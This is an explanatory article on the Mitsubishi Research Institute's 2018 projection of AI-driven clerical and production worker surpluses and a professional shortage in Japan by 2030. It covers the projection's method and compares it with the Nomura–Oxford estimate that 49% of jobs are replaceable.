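# Mitsubishi Research Institute's Projections of AI's Effect on Jobs in Japan

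## What the Mitsubishi Research Institute projected, and why

In July 2018 the Mitsubishi Research Institute (MRI), a think tank in Tokyo, projected that by 2030 artificial intelligence and robots would leave Japan with 1.2 million too many clerical workers, 900,000 too many production workers and 1.7 million too few professional and technical workers. Japan's official clerical group covers office, accounting and similar administrative work. The professional and technical group includes engineers, researchers, doctors, nurses and teachers. MRI's production group also covers transport and construction.

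The Mitsubishi Research Institute (MRI) dates from 1970 and grew out of the Mitsubishi group. It had about 4,700 staff in September 2025, including those in its large IT services business, according to the recruitment site MyVision. Yoko Takeda, then MRI's chief economist and head of its Policy and Economy Research Center, presented the projection to the government.

The projections grew out of MRI's 2017 estimate of the social effects of new technology. MRI kept that estimate's method for working out how many workers employers would need, and published the new figures on 9 July 2018 in its outlook for the Japanese and world economy for fiscal years 2018 to 2030. Later that month it began a series of articles on how to get through what it called the age of the "great mismatch". The series had at least nine parts, and in 2023 MRI was still referring readers to the eighth and ninth, both on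 adult education.

On 5 February 2019 Takeda presented the projection to a subcommittee of the Labour Policy Council, which advises the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare. Takeda was a member of the subcommittee. The slides, Takeda (2019), *技術革新（AI等）の動向と労働への影響等について* ("Trends in AI and other new technology and their effects on labour"), repeat the July figures. The subcommittee drew on these figures in its June 2019 report, which the ministry summarised in *労働政策基本部会報告書について* (2019) ("On the report of the basic labour policy subcommittee"). The report mentions an estimate that office automation software will produce a surplus of clerical workers while professionals run short, and its reference materials include Takeda's submission. On 27 June 2019 MRI gave a public lecture that explained the reasoning more fully, *職の大ミスマッチ時代を乗り越える人材戦略* (2019) ("A human-resources strategy for getting through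 the age of the great job mismatch").

### A forecast of surplus in a year of shortage

In 2018, the usual worry in Japan was a shortage of workers. Unemployment averaged 2.4% that year, and there were 1.61 job openings for every applicant. Naoko Ishihara of the Recruit Works Institute compared those levels with the peak of the bubble economy around 1990 in *人手不足の実態と、その解消シナリオ* ("The reality of the labour shortage and scenarios for ending it"). The population aged 15 to 64 had fallen from 87.2 million in 1995 to 75.5 million.

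Other forecasters expected labour shortages to continue. The Persol Research Institute and Chuo University's *労働市場の未来推計 2030* (2018) ("Future estimates of the labour market 2030") came out a few months after MRI's outlook. It put the shortage in 2030 at 6.44 million workers, 2.12 million of them professionals, according to Daigaku Journal Online. In that forecast, AI and other innovations would make up for 2.98 million of the missing workers, and employing more women, older people and foreigners would make up for the rest. Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting (MURC), a separate institute despite the similar name, had published a similar forecast in March 2018. MURC's *日本経済の中期見通し（2017～2030年度）* (2018) ("Medium-term outlook for the Japanese economy") projects that shortages will worsen through the 2020s and that the labour supply will shrink faster from 2025.

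MRI expected the pressure to ease at about that point. According to the ministry's summary of the hearing, *第12回労働政策審議会労働政策基本部会（２月５日開催） ヒアリング概要*, Takeda told the subcommittee that the labour market would stay tight until the mid-2020s, loosen in the second half of the decade and no longer be tight by around 2030. Takeda started from the odd fact that people were predicting both that Japan would run out of workers and that machines would take their jobs. Another member at the same meeting, Ishiyama, wanted the government to set a target for how many of the missing workers AI should replace, and by when.

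The two kinds of forecast differ on whether automation will save more labour than Japan loses as its population falls. A labour ministry study group had already surveyed companies, at a time when an estimate that 49% of Japan's workforce held replaceable jobs was widely quoted. It reasoned that AI can cause unemployment if it saves more labour than the country is short of, but that otherwise nobody need lose work because of it. MRI projected that automation would eliminate 7.3 million jobs and new technology would create 4 million, a net loss of 3.3 million. That is slightly more than the projected fall of 2.9 million in the number of people available to work.

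Ishihara's figures also suggest that the shrinking population did not fully explain the worker shortage of 2018. The number of people in work had barely fallen, from a peak of 65.6 million in 1997 to 65.3 million in 2017. There were nearly 5 million fewer young workers, but women and older people had filled the gap. Employers in construction, transport, care, hotels and restaurants could not find staff, and small firms struggled far more than large ones. Some of the shortage was already a problem of how workers were distributed across industries and firms.

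### Surplus, shortage and mismatch

MRI compares the supply of workers in each occupation group with the demand for them and reports how far the balance has moved since 2015. A surplus means that supply has grown relative to demand, and a shortage means that it has fallen. The forecast surplus of 1.2 million clerical workers therefore means that supply will have grown by 1.2 million relative to demand since 2015, not that 1.2 million clerks will be unemployed.

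MRI uses "mismatch" to mean a surplus of workers in some occupations alongside a shortage in others. Its headline figures are surpluses totalling 2.1 million people and a shortage of 1.7 million. A forecast of the total alone would show a labour market close to balance, but a surplus accountant cannot fill a software engineering vacancy without retraining, and Takeda presented this as the real problem.

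MRI borrowed an idea from three economists, David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, to explain which jobs technology would hit. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), they treated a job as a bundle of tasks and asked which ones a computer could take over. They distinguished routine tasks, which follow set procedures, from non-routine ones. They also distinguished cognitive tasks, done mainly by thinking, from manual tasks, done mainly by physical work. In MRI's illustration, a bank teller's record-keeping is routine and cognitive, medical diagnosis is non-routine and cognitive, repetitive assembly is routine and manual, and truck driving is non-routine and manual.

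MRI then placed Japanese occupations on the same two axes, using scores from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. The table shows how many workers were in each quadrant in 2015 and how many MRI thought Japan would need in 2030 if the technology advanced as expected. These counts are based on the census, while the headline figures are based on the Labour Force Survey, so their totals do not match.

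| Kind of work | Examples on MRI's map | Workers, 2015 | Workers needed, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine cognitive | Corporate planning, development, design | 9.0 million | 10.0 million |
| Non-routine manual | Nursing, policing, firefighting | 3.5 million | 4.2 million |
| Routine cognitive | Office work, accounting, meter reading | 18.8 million | 16.5 million |
| Routine manual | Production, driving, construction, cleaning | 24.5 million | 22.5 million |

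Driving is the textbook example of non-routine manual work in the 2003 scheme, because nobody could write down rules for handling a truck in traffic, but it counts as routine on MRI's map. MRI scores occupations on qualities such as originality, leadership and sociability, and labels the non-routine end of its axis "creative", which seems to explain the difference. A job can score low on all of those qualities and still be very hard to automate. For example, MRI's map puts care work on the routine side, but MRI expected it to grow.

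By this measure, 78% of Japanese workers were in routine jobs in 2015. The non-routine share, 22%, was about two-thirds of the American figure and half the British one, and MRI saw little sign that the routine share was shrinking. Takeda concluded that Japan had unusually many workers in jobs exposed to automation and unusually few in the jobs that would expand.

### When the changes would come

MRI expected the clerical surplus first, as specialised AI (systems built for one kind of task) began to reduce office work in the early 2020s. The production surplus would follow in the second half of the decade, as production processes were automated with networked sensors to collect data, AI to analyse it and robots to do the physical work. Over the same years, the shortage of professionals would grow, especially of people who could lead technical innovation and apply it in a business.

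MRI had the AI of its day in mind. The technology roadmap in its 2019 lecture places image recognition and the board game Go in the present, and natural-language understanding in the future.

MRI expected few occupations to vanish. It thought that routine tasks would drop out of every kind of job, leaving people with the rest. It projected that more than 80% of routine cognitive jobs would survive to 2030 with altered content. MRI expected the fastest change and the hardest competition in the growing quarter of the map, and thought some workers there would lose their places too. According to the ministry's summary, Takeda added that routine workers would still outnumber non-routine ones in 2030, and that this was partly welcome because older people would need work that they could do with machines making up for failing strength.

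### The FLAP cycle

Takeda proposed moving people towards non-routine work through a cycle that MRI named FLAP, for Find, Learn, Act and Perform. Workers find out how technology is changing the tasks in their job and how well their aptitudes fit. They learn what they lack, act by moving to different work, and perform in the new role. MRI attached a reform to each step. For learning, it wanted training and qualifications that assume the new technology is in use. For the move to different work, it wanted changes to company pensions, retirement allowances, pay and appraisal, and better job-matching services. For the last step, it called for tracking how people do and sharing the results.

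The 2019 lecture gives Rational, a German maker of ovens for professional kitchens, as an example of such a move. About 400 of its 1,900 employees used to be chefs. They now sell the ovens by showing restaurants how to use them, or turn recipes into automatic cooking programs.

In February 2019 Takeda named three conditions for the cycle to work: willing individuals, visible information about jobs, and institutions that reward people for gaining skills. By June MRI had added a fourth, a pool of anonymised career data that would show which training was effective.

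MRI had survey data on the first condition from April 2017, more than a year before the projection. Of 1,260 workers in their 20s and 30s, 841 expected AI or robots to affect their jobs in some way, and MRI asked those 841 what they would do about it.

| Response if AI and robots spread | Share of the 841 |
|---|---|
| Learn new skills and try a different occupation or company | 8% |
| Learn new skills and move, within the company, to work that machines cannot easily do | 25% |
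| Look for the same job at another company that still needs it | 10% |
| Leave simple tasks to machines and specialise in higher-value work in the same job | 24% |
| Nothing in particular | 34% |

Takeda stressed the first two answers, which together make up the third of respondents who would learn new skills, and argued that workers were willing to retrain and lacked only the means. The figures can also be read more pessimistically, since the most common answer was to do nothing, and only 8%, or roughly 70 people, would retrain and leave their occupation or employer. The survey also partly covered the wrong age group for the purpose, because MRI described the workers in routine jobs as older. Evidence on adult education was also discouraging, as people aged 30 or over made up 13.2% of those starting master's degrees in Japan in 2016, compared with an average of 28.8% across the rich countries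 of the OECD.

Job information was the condition closest to being met. The United States had put O*NET online in 1998, and the labour ministry planned to open a Japanese version in fiscal 2020 with entries for about 500 occupations. Takeda hoped that workers who could see the prospects and requirements of other jobs would be more willing to train for them.

Workers would also need a reason to retrain, so Takeda compared pay in the two countries. In 2015, the degree to which a job was non-routine accounted for 48% of the variation in average annual earnings across occupations in the United States and 24% in Japan. According to the ministry's summary, Takeda said the two were statistically uncorrelated in Japan, which is too strong a claim given the 24% figure. MRI's fitted curves do show a smaller pay increase in Japan. Near the middle of the scale, one step towards non-routine work is associated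 with about 10% higher pay in Japan and 15% in the United States. A Japanese clerk who retrained for more creative work could expect to earn more, but would gain less than an American making the same move.

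## How MRI calculated the surplus and the shortage

MRI forecast how many workers employers would need in 2030 and how many would be available, then compared the two by industry, occupation, sex and age group. MRI's 2019 lecture shows the steps in one diagram and gives a result for each technology. A second tool, the map of routine and non-routine work, sorts workers by the tasks they do.

MRI began with industries and asked how technology would change their output and staffing, while most forecasters of the time asked whether a machine could do a given occupation or task. In a review for the National Diet Library, *AI等の技術の雇用への影響をめぐる議論* ("Discussions over automation and the future of employment"), Hirose (2020) therefore groups MRI with the Boston Consulting Group, which had written similar scenarios for German industry.

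### Demand: a baseline and 15 scenarios

To estimate demand for workers, MRI started with the baseline in its medium- and long-term economic forecast, then added 15 technology scenarios covering 10 fields. Each scenario describes a field after digital technology has spread through it and includes an estimate of how much output and employment will have changed by 2030.

| Scenario | Output (trillion yen) | Jobs |
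|---|---|---|
| **Existing industries** | | |
| Consumer manufacturing and distribution | +10.4 | −722,000 |
| Manufacturing for other businesses | +5.8 | +48,000 |
| Self-driving vehicles | +1.5 | −266,000 |
| New financial services | +2.9 | +192,000 |
| More varied and interactive services | +7.9 | −548,000 |
| Farming run as an industry | +2.4 | −469,000 |
| White-collar work | 0.0 | −2,085,000 |
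| Medical, care and health services | −1.6 | −258,000 |
| Construction with less labour | +1.1 | −429,000 |
| **New industries** | | |
| Recording people's lives as data | +0.8 | +97,000 |
| Virtual reality | +2.4 | +157,000 |
| Real-world leisure | +0.6 | +36,000 |
| Technology that extends human abilities | +0.7 | +153,000 |
| Security across physical and digital space | +1.5 | +156,000 |
| **Supplying AI and robots to other industries** | +12.2 | +666,000 |

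Existing industries lose 4.54 million jobs while their output grows by about 30 trillion yen. The new industries add 600,000 jobs and supplying AI and robots adds 670,000, which leaves a net loss of 3.27 million jobs.

MRI also expresses this result as 7.3 million jobs lost and 4 million created. The scenarios with net job gains add a total of only 1.5 million, so the other 2.5 million new jobs must appear in fields where automation is also removing jobs. Because the lecture gives only the net change for each scenario, readers can reproduce the net loss of 3.3 million, but they cannot tell what most of the 4 million new jobs are or whether displaced workers could do them.

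The white-collar scenario removes 2.085 million jobs, nearly two-thirds of the net loss, and adds nothing to output. MRI in effect assumes that offices will do the same work with 2 million fewer people. The slides do not give the share of firms that would automate, the hours each would save or the occupations that would lose jobs.

Plans at Japan's largest banks suggest that job cuts are smaller than the amount of labour saved. According to Hirose, Mitsubishi UFJ planned to remove work equal to 9,500 people by the end of fiscal 2023 but to reduce its staff by about 6,000. Sumitomo Mitsui planned to remove the work of 5,000 people by the end of fiscal 2019 and to reduce its staff by about 4,000. These banks, which were also merging branches, expected to keep staff equal to between a fifth and just over a third of the labour they saved. If MRI counted all saved office work as lost jobs, its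 white-collar figure is too high.

Cost also affects how quickly firms automate. Yamamoto (2017) argues, in slides for a government panel titled *労働経済学研究に基づくAIネットワーク化の労働市場への影響* ("Effects of AI networking on the labour market, based on research in labour economics"), that a firm gains from replacing a worker only if the worker costs more than the machine and the cost of adjustment combined. For regular employees in Japan, the adjustment cost includes dismissing them and losing the money already spent on training them. Yamamoto thought this might explain why earlier computers had displaced relatively few regular staff, and noted that the clerical share of Japanese employment had tended to rise.

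Yamamoto expected AI to hit non-regular workers (those on part-time, temporary or agency contracts) hard and to spare regular staff at first. Regular staff could then face sudden losses as machines became cheaper, because firms had left so much routine work in their jobs. Nakayama uses MRI's map and reaches the same conclusion in *技術と雇用* ("Technology and employment"), a chapter for the Asia Pacific Institute of Research. MRI's slides contain no machine prices or dismissal costs and do not separate regular from non-regular workers. In a December 2025 presentation, researchers at the Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry (RIETI) adopted a stricter test. They counted technology as usable only if a firm of about 500 employees could install it within a year and save more than it cost.

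### Supply: past trends continued

On the supply side, MRI started from official population projections, which allow for low birth rates and longer lives. It applied a projected employment rate to each sex and age group, then distributed the workers among industries and occupations according to past trends. In outline:

Supply to an occupation = population × employment rate × share of workers in that occupation

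MRI added this up across sexes, ages and industries. The total falls by 2.87 million between 2015 and 2030. The slides do not give the projected employment rates or the years MRI based its trends on.

MRI describes this as the supply that would result if things took their course. That is a sensible basis for a warning because it shows what would happen if nobody responded, but the assumption also creates some of the projected mismatch. If the clerical share of employment has been rising, extending that trend puts a growing share of workers in clerical work while the demand projection removes clerical jobs.

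The choice of years could change the clerical surplus considerably. Komatsu and Mugiyama (2021), in *日本版O-NETの数値情報を使用した応用研究の可能性* ("The potential for applied research using the Japanese O-NET's numerical data"), found that routine cognitive tasks became more common until about 2000 and levelled off from 2005. Extending a trend that includes the 1990s would therefore give a higher projection of clerks in 2030 than extending one that begins in 2005. Komatsu and Mugiyama (2025), in *日本の労働市場におけるタスクの分布の変化と要因* ("Changes in the distribution of tasks in Japan's labour market and their causes"), which covers 1980 to 2020, traced the rise mainly to changes in the mix of industries, especially the decline of farming, forestry and fishing. Those industries have far fewer workers left to lose, which is another reason to doubt that the earlier rise would continue.

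### The balance, and what could change it

Demand for workers falls by 3.27 million and supply by 2.87 million, leaving a surplus of about 400,000 people. The headline figures give the same total, since surpluses of 1.2 million clerical workers and 900,000 production workers, minus a shortage of 1.7 million professionals, come to 400,000. MRI also tracked managers and sales and service workers, whose surpluses and shortages must roughly cancel out.

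These sums add up without any contribution from the baseline. Either MRI expected total demand to stay level without the new technology, or it included the baseline's changes in the other figures. Even if total demand stayed level, it could still shift between occupations. For example, MRI expected care work to grow, even though its scenario for medical, care and health services removes 258,000 jobs. Population ageing in the baseline may explain that growth, but the slides do not show the baseline by occupation.

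The surplus of 400,000 is smaller than a 1% error in the supply forecast, which would amount to 650,000 people in a workforce of about 65 million. If the white-collar scenario removed a fifth fewer jobs, the surplus would disappear, and without that scenario Japan would be 1.7 million workers short. MRI's expectation that labour shortages would end by 2030 therefore depends heavily on the white-collar scenario. The shortage of professionals probably depends on it much less. The clerical surplus must depend on it heavily, although MRI does not show how many of the 2.085 million lost jobs are clerical.

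Another difficulty is that MRI measured every gap from 2015, which in effect treats each occupation as balanced in that year. If employers were already short of 300,000 professionals in 2015, they would be short of 2 million in 2030, not 1.7 million. The same problem affects Takeda's statement, in the labour ministry's summary, that the labour market would no longer be tight by about 2030. A surplus of 400,000 measured from 2015 shows only that the market would be slightly looser than it was in 2015, so if employers were struggling to hire then, many still would be in 2030.

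No step in MRI's diagram lets wages respond to a surplus or a shortage. The theory behind its routine and non-routine categories does include wages. In the version that Yamamoto presents, output Y depends on routine labour R, computers C and non-routine labour N:

Y = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Computers and routine workers can replace each other, so the formula adds them together. β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of non-routine work in production. When computers become 1% cheaper, pay for non-routine work rises by about 1/β per cent relative to routine pay. If β is one half, the rise is 2%. The higher relative pay draws workers out of routine jobs. MRI adopted the theory's classification of tasks, but its diagram does not include this movement of workers.

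Other Japanese forecasters did model such adjustments. Persol and Chuo University, with help from the Chuo economist Masahiro Abe, built a model that estimates wages and labour force participation together with the labour shortage. Persol's previous forecast, from 2016, had only extended about ten years of trends, and Persol changed its method to improve accuracy. The Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training (JILPT), a government research body, also included a block in its 2018 model that adjusts labour supply and demand to each other. JILPT contracted the calculations to MRI Research Associates, an MRI subsidiary, so the MRI group had experience with this kind of model.

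If wages could adjust, some of MRI's gaps would close before 2030. Clerical pay would fall behind, some firms would keep their clerks for longer, and more students would choose engineering. Takeda's pay comparison partly justifies leaving wages out of the calculation. If Japanese employers pay only a small premium for non-routine work, people may move between occupations in response to wages more slowly than the theory implies.

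### Building the task map

To place jobs on its map, MRI used the 966 occupations in O*NET. The database scores each one on qualities such as originality, where chief executives get 4.62 and drivers of mine shuttle cars get 1.25. Takeda's slides describe the procedure:

1. MRI took 212 attributes from seven O*NET tables, which cover abilities, skills, interests, work values, work styles, work activities and working conditions.
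2. It selected 67 that seemed suitable for separating routine from non-routine work, or manual from cognitive work.
3. It used correlations and principal component analysis to turn those scores into a position on each axis. Principal component analysis combines many related scores into a few that preserve as much of the variation between occupations as possible.
4. It linked the 966 American occupations to the 232 detailed occupations in the Japanese census.
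5. It connected the result to its own labour forecast, so that it could plot the number of workers in each occupation and the expected change.

The slides list 16 components of the routine axis, including originality, decision-making, leadership and analytical thinking. They list nine for the manual axis, including physical strength, repair work, standing and wearing safety equipment. They do not list all 67 attributes or give their weights.

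MRI also does not say where it drew the line between routine and non-routine work. Principal component analysis normally sets zero at the average of its input data. If MRI drew the line there and gave each O*NET occupation equal weight, "routine" means less creative than the average American occupation. O*NET divides professional work into many narrow occupations, which would raise that average and push more workers below the line. The finding that 78% of Japanese workers do routine jobs therefore does not mean that machines could do 78% of the work.

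In the map's headcounts, non-routine cognitive jobs increase by 11% from 2015 to 2030 and non-routine manual jobs by 20%, while routine cognitive jobs decrease by 12% and routine manual jobs by 8%. Takeda's slides give these changes as 10%, 16%, 14% and 9%, apparently because MRI divided the changes in headcount by the 2030 figures rather than the 2015 figures.

MRI's procedure gives each occupation a single position on the map and does not move it as the work changes. The map can therefore show a clerk becoming an engineer, but not a clerk's job becoming less routine. MRI expected most occupations to survive but lose their routine tasks, and it thought this would be more common than workers changing occupations.

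The map and the headline projection start from different totals because the map uses the census and the projection uses the Labour Force Survey, a sample survey of households. The map covers 55.8 million workers in 2015, several million fewer than were in work. It shows the total need for workers falling by 2.6 million, compared with 3.3 million in the headline projection. Relative to their starting totals, the two falls are similar, at about 5% each.

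However, their occupational figures measure different things. The loss of 2.3 million routine cognitive jobs on the map is a fall in demand alone, across all the jobs MRI places in that quadrant. The clerical surplus also reflects supply and covers only one official occupation group.

### Japan, the United States and Britain

MRI applied the same O*NET scores to the occupations of all three countries. MRI's lecture gives these shares of workers for 2015:

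| Kind of work | Japan | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine cognitive | 16% | 24% | 34% |
| Non-routine manual | 6% | 10% | 11% |
| Routine cognitive | 34% | 28% | 24% |
| Routine manual | 44% | 39% | 30% |

Non-routine work accounts for 22% of workers in Japan, 34% in the United States and 45% in the United Kingdom. Because an occupation gets the same score in every country, these differences can come only from the mix of occupations and from how MRI matched the national occupation lists. They cannot show whether a Japanese accountant's work is more routine than an American accountant's.

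In a RIETI paper on linking O*NET to a Japanese social survey, *多次元的職業スキル尺度の作成とその社会・経済調査データとのリンク* ("Creating multidimensional measures of occupational skill and linking them to social and economic survey data"), Yamaguchi (2023) notes that Japanese and American occupation codes do not correspond one to one, which complicates the matching. Going back to O*NET's finer categories reduces that problem. Yamaguchi also objects that skills measured in American jobs may not describe Japanese ones even where the codes match, which is harder to fix.

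American scores may make some Japanese office jobs look more routine than they are. In *タスクの日米比較からみた日本の労働市場の特徴と変化* ("Features of and changes in Japan's labour market, from a comparison of Japanese and American tasks"), JILPT (2024) explains that many Japanese firms move employees flexibly between posts and grade them by general ability rather than by the job they hold. Yamamoto likewise describes regular employees in Japan as generalists who do other work alongside the tasks that computers can take over. MRI had little choice but to use American scores in 2018, because the labour ministry did not release Japan's own O-NET until March 2020.

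Survey data support MRI's claim that Japan has relatively little non-routine work, but not the size of the gaps in the table. Yamamoto cites an index that De La Rica and Gortazar built in 2016 from the OECD's survey of adult skills, which asks people what they do at work. Japan ranks as the fourth most routine of 22 countries, well above the United States and Britain. Its high rank comes more from having the lowest score for non-routine manual tasks than from its score for routine tasks, which is only slightly above average. The United States is the least routine of all, whereas MRI puts Britain well ahead of it in non-routine work.

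## How the projection differs from the NRI–Oxford estimate, and how both were received

When MRI published its projection, Japanese officials and journalists already had a more alarming estimate to quote. In December 2015, the Nomura Research Institute (NRI), another Tokyo think tank, and two Oxford researchers estimated that 49% of Japan's workforce was in occupations that machines could technically take over within 10 to 20 years. That was some 32 million people in a workforce of about 65 million, while MRI's surpluses came to 2.1 million. Both results can be right, because NRI counted everyone in occupations whose work a machine could do, while MRI estimated how far the supply of workers would outgrow employers' need for them.

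### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

The Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, first applied their method to the United States. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), they began with the theory of routine and non-routine tasks that MRI would also use, but argued that machine learning could now take over many non-routine tasks, given enough data to learn from. They kept the theory's production formula but let computers replace labour on any task computers could do, routine or not. They thought almost every task was already automatable in principle, except for three kinds of work: perceiving and handling irregular objects, creative work, and social work such as negotiation, persuasion and care. For example, they reclassified driving as automatable because sensors and detailed road maps had made it manageable.

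Osborne and Frey (2018) describe the calculation in *Automation and the future of work*. Machine-learning experts read the O*NET task descriptions for 70 occupations and judged whether computers could do each task, given the best available equipment and the relevant data. An algorithm then learned how the automatable occupations differed from the others on features that O*NET records for every occupation, such as how often workers negotiate or look after customers. It used those features to predict whether another 632 occupations were automatable. The 702 occupations covered 97% of the American workforce.

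The algorithm could override the experts' judgments. For example, the experts had judged that computers could not do a waiter's job, but the algorithm classed waiters as similar to workers in automatable occupations. Osborne and Frey say that the opening of a restaurant chain without waiters in 2016 proved the algorithm right. This is weak evidence, since one such chain shows only that some restaurants can operate without waiters.

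The last step was to choose a cut-off. Koichi Iwamoto of RIETI and the statistician Yuta Tagami give the distribution in *人工知能AI等が雇用に与える影響；日本の実態* (2018) ("The effects of AI on employment: the situation in Japan"). Occupations with a probability above 70% employed 47% of American workers, those between 30% and 70% employed 19%, and those below 30% employed 33%. The famous 47% is the top band, so it counts every worker in an occupation at 71% and none in an occupation at 69%. The probability is the model's estimate of how likely it is that a computer could do the occupation, not the share of workers who would lose their jobs.

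### From 702 American occupations to 601 Japanese ones

NRI needed a Japanese equivalent of O*NET. It used a 2012 JILPT study of 601 occupations, according to its press release, *日本の労働人口の49％が人工知能やロボット等で代替可能に* (2015) ("49% of Japan's workforce replaceable by AI, robots and the like"). JILPT had asked at least 30 people in each occupation about their skills, knowledge, interests, values and working conditions. MRI could therefore have used Japanese scores in 2018, before the official Japanese O-NET existed, although some would have come from very few questionnaires.

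Etona Ueda, an NRI consultant, explained the next steps to a labour ministry subcommittee in December 2017, in slides titled *AIと共存する未来* ("A future of coexistence with AI"). An Oxford workshop used the history of automation and current technology to pick occupations that computers seemed certain to take over and others that they seemed certain not to. NRI checked the choices against Japanese job definitions and replaced some. Each occupation had scores on 30 factors, and the model kept the ten factors that best separated the two groups.

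The model was a Gaussian process classifier, which assumes that occupations with similar scores are about equally easy to automate. NRI tested three ways of measuring similarity and chose the squared-exponential kernel. In its standard form, the similarity of two occupations with scores x and x′ is

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

Similarity is 1 when the scores are identical and falls towards zero as they move apart, with ℓ controlling how quickly it falls. An occupation close to the "certain" examples on one side gets a probability near 100% or 0%, while one far from all of them gets an intermediate probability.

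NRI then set its cut-off at 66% and calculated:

Replaceable share = workers in occupations at 66% or above ÷ all workers

The result was 49%. NRI's chart shows it beside 47% for the United States and 35% for Britain, but the American figure uses the 70% cut-off, which is higher than the Japanese one. Japan's lower cut-off can only raise its share. The effect is probably small if Japanese occupations cluster near 0% and 100% as the American ones do, but the two-point difference between Japan and the United States is too small to mean much.

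Ueda's slides report an AUC of 98.9%, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen automatable occupation above a randomly chosen non-automatable one. The score measures how well the model matches the workshop's labels, but not whether those labels were right, and the workshop deliberately picked clear cases. Benjamin David's *Computer technology and probable job destructions in Japan*, also from 2015, put the susceptible share of jobs at about 55%. That is six points above the NRI–Oxford estimate, a difference of roughly 4 million workers.

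### What each figure counts

| | NRI–Oxford estimate | MRI projection |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Could a machine do all the work of a person in this occupation? | How will the need for workers change relative to supply? |
| Period | 10 to 20 years from 2015 | 2015 to 2030 |
| Jobs that technology creates | Left out | 4 million |
| Fall in the number of available workers | Left out | 2.9 million |
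| Jobs that machines could do in part | Left out | Expected to be common |
| Occupational scores | Japanese questionnaires | American O*NET, for the task map only |

NRI's period of 10 to 20 years from 2015, or 2025 to 2035, overlaps with MRI's. However, NRI estimated when machines would be able to do the work, while MRI's dates are for when employers would have acted on that ability. Osborne and Frey say their American study gave no timeline.

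The two measures can differ widely for clerical work. NRI's release lists 100 highly replaceable occupations, and 15 of them have the Japanese word for "clerk" in their titles, including general, accounting, personnel, insurance and government clerks. The list also includes bank tellers, receptionists and data-entry workers. NRI's method counts everyone in an occupation once it passes 66%.

MRI's method starts with the same workers but estimates how many offices will still need in 2030 and how many people will be available. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that a country has 10 million clerks and every clerical occupation scores 95% for replaceability. NRI's method counts all 10 million as replaceable. If offices automate enough by 2030 to need 15% fewer clerks, demand falls to 8.5 million. If population decline cuts supply by 3%, to 9.7 million, the surplus is 1.2 million. If supply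 also fell by 15%, there would be no surplus, but NRI's method would still count all 10 million clerks as replaceable.

The 49% figure therefore cannot confirm or refute MRI's projected clerical surplus, which depends on how much office work employers actually automate by 2030. The NRI release does not predict this, and says that labour supply and demand and other social conditions will strongly affect whether replacement happens.

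The two studies broadly agree. NRI's list of highly replaceable occupations is mostly office, factory, driving and cleaning jobs, and its hardest-to-replace list includes doctors, teachers, designers and care workers. But the first list also includes telecommunications engineers and surveyors, who belong to the professional and technical group in which MRI projected a shortage of 1.7 million workers, so some occupations in that group could lose jobs even if the group as a whole has a shortage.

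### The objection that jobs are bundles of tasks

The main criticism of the Frey and Osborne method is that machines take over tasks, and few jobs consist entirely of tasks that a machine can do. Iwamoto (2019), in *人工知能（AI）等と「雇用の未来」「人材育成・働き方」* ("AI, the future of employment, training and ways of working"), gives the example of a shop assistant, who smiles, greets the customer, explains the product, takes the money and hands over the goods, among other tasks, so a machine that takes the money does only part of the job.

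Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) redid the estimate on that basis in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*. They used the OECD's survey of adult skills, in which individuals report what they do at work, so two people with the same job title can face different risks. The share of workers with a risk above 70% averaged 9% across 21 countries. It was also 9% in the United States and, as Iwamoto reports, 7% in Japan. Most workers in Frey and Osborne's estimate are either almost certain to be replaceable or almost certain not to be, while most in the task-based estimate fall in the middle, with about half their tasks automatable.

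Japan's 7% is unexpectedly low, because the index that Yamamoto cites, built from the same survey, ranks Japanese work among the most routine. Both findings could be true if Japanese workers do a lot of routine work mixed with other duties. Such jobs would raise the country's average for routine work without passing the 70% threshold. This would fit the accounts of Japanese regular employees as generalists, although neither study tests this explanation.

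Osborne and Frey defended their 47% estimate in 2018, after a newer OECD study found that only 14% of jobs had a risk of automation above 70%. They doubted that work varies enough within occupations to explain the gap, since a taxi driver's job is much the same everywhere. Where tasks do differ, they expected firms to simplify them so that machines could do them. Farm labourers in 1900 did somewhat different work depending on soil and weather, but nearly all of them in rich countries ended up with tractors. Their 2013 paper gives an example from Japan, where builders make parts of houses in factories and robots can do work there that they couldn't do on a building site.

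Osborne and Frey also objected to how the critics built their models. Arntz and colleagues' model includes workers' sex, age, education and income, so a taxi driver with a doctorate appears safer from self-driving cars than one without. The newer OECD study left out these characteristics, but they said its model was worse than theirs at predicting the labels of occupations hidden from it. Frey complained to the New Statesman that the OECD had not published data showing that variation within occupations explained the gap.

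The point about personal characteristics is good. The accuracy test is weaker support because the hidden labels are the Oxford experts' own judgements, which a model can reproduce very well without predicting automation. The cut-off may matter as much as the model. The newer OECD study gave another 32% of jobs a 50% to 70% probability of automation, so a cut-off of 50% would have produced a headline figure of 46%, almost the same as Frey and Osborne's.

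NRI conceded more to its critics. In *The individuality and human resource diversity required in the age of AI*, on NRI's website, Ueda denies that AI can replace all the jobs in an occupation. Ueda says a bank clerk's form-checking will probably disappear, but answering customers' questions and advising them on investments will not. The critics make the same argument, which is hard to reconcile with NRI's definition, under which a computer must be able to do all of a person's work. By that standard, bank tellers should not be on NRI's list. In slides from December 2017, Ueda calls the 49% the technical potential for complete replacement and "so to speak, the maximum", and says public acceptance, cost, ethics and law could keep automation below that level.

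The criticism applies to MRI's task map, which gives each occupation one score. Like Frey and Osborne's estimates, the map misses differences between people with the same job title. The finding that 78% of Japanese workers do routine jobs has the same weakness. But the surplus and shortage come from the technology scenarios, which do not require a machine to take over an entire occupation.

MRI's scenarios could still overstate job losses, as the large banks' plans suggest. When software takes over a third of every clerk's tasks, an employer can cut a third of the clerks or give all of them other work.

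### The 49% in the press

NRI warned readers about the limits of its estimate, but not prominently. The release has 49% in its title and "technically" in its first subheading. NRI explained in a note near the end that it had ignored labour demand and partial replacement. Vice's *Robots could take over nearly 50 percent of jobs in Japan* quoted NRI's Yumi Wakao calling the result "only a hypothetical technical calculation". BGR's *Robots could take half of all Japanese jobs within 20 years* (2015) repeated Wakao's caveat but left it out of the headline.

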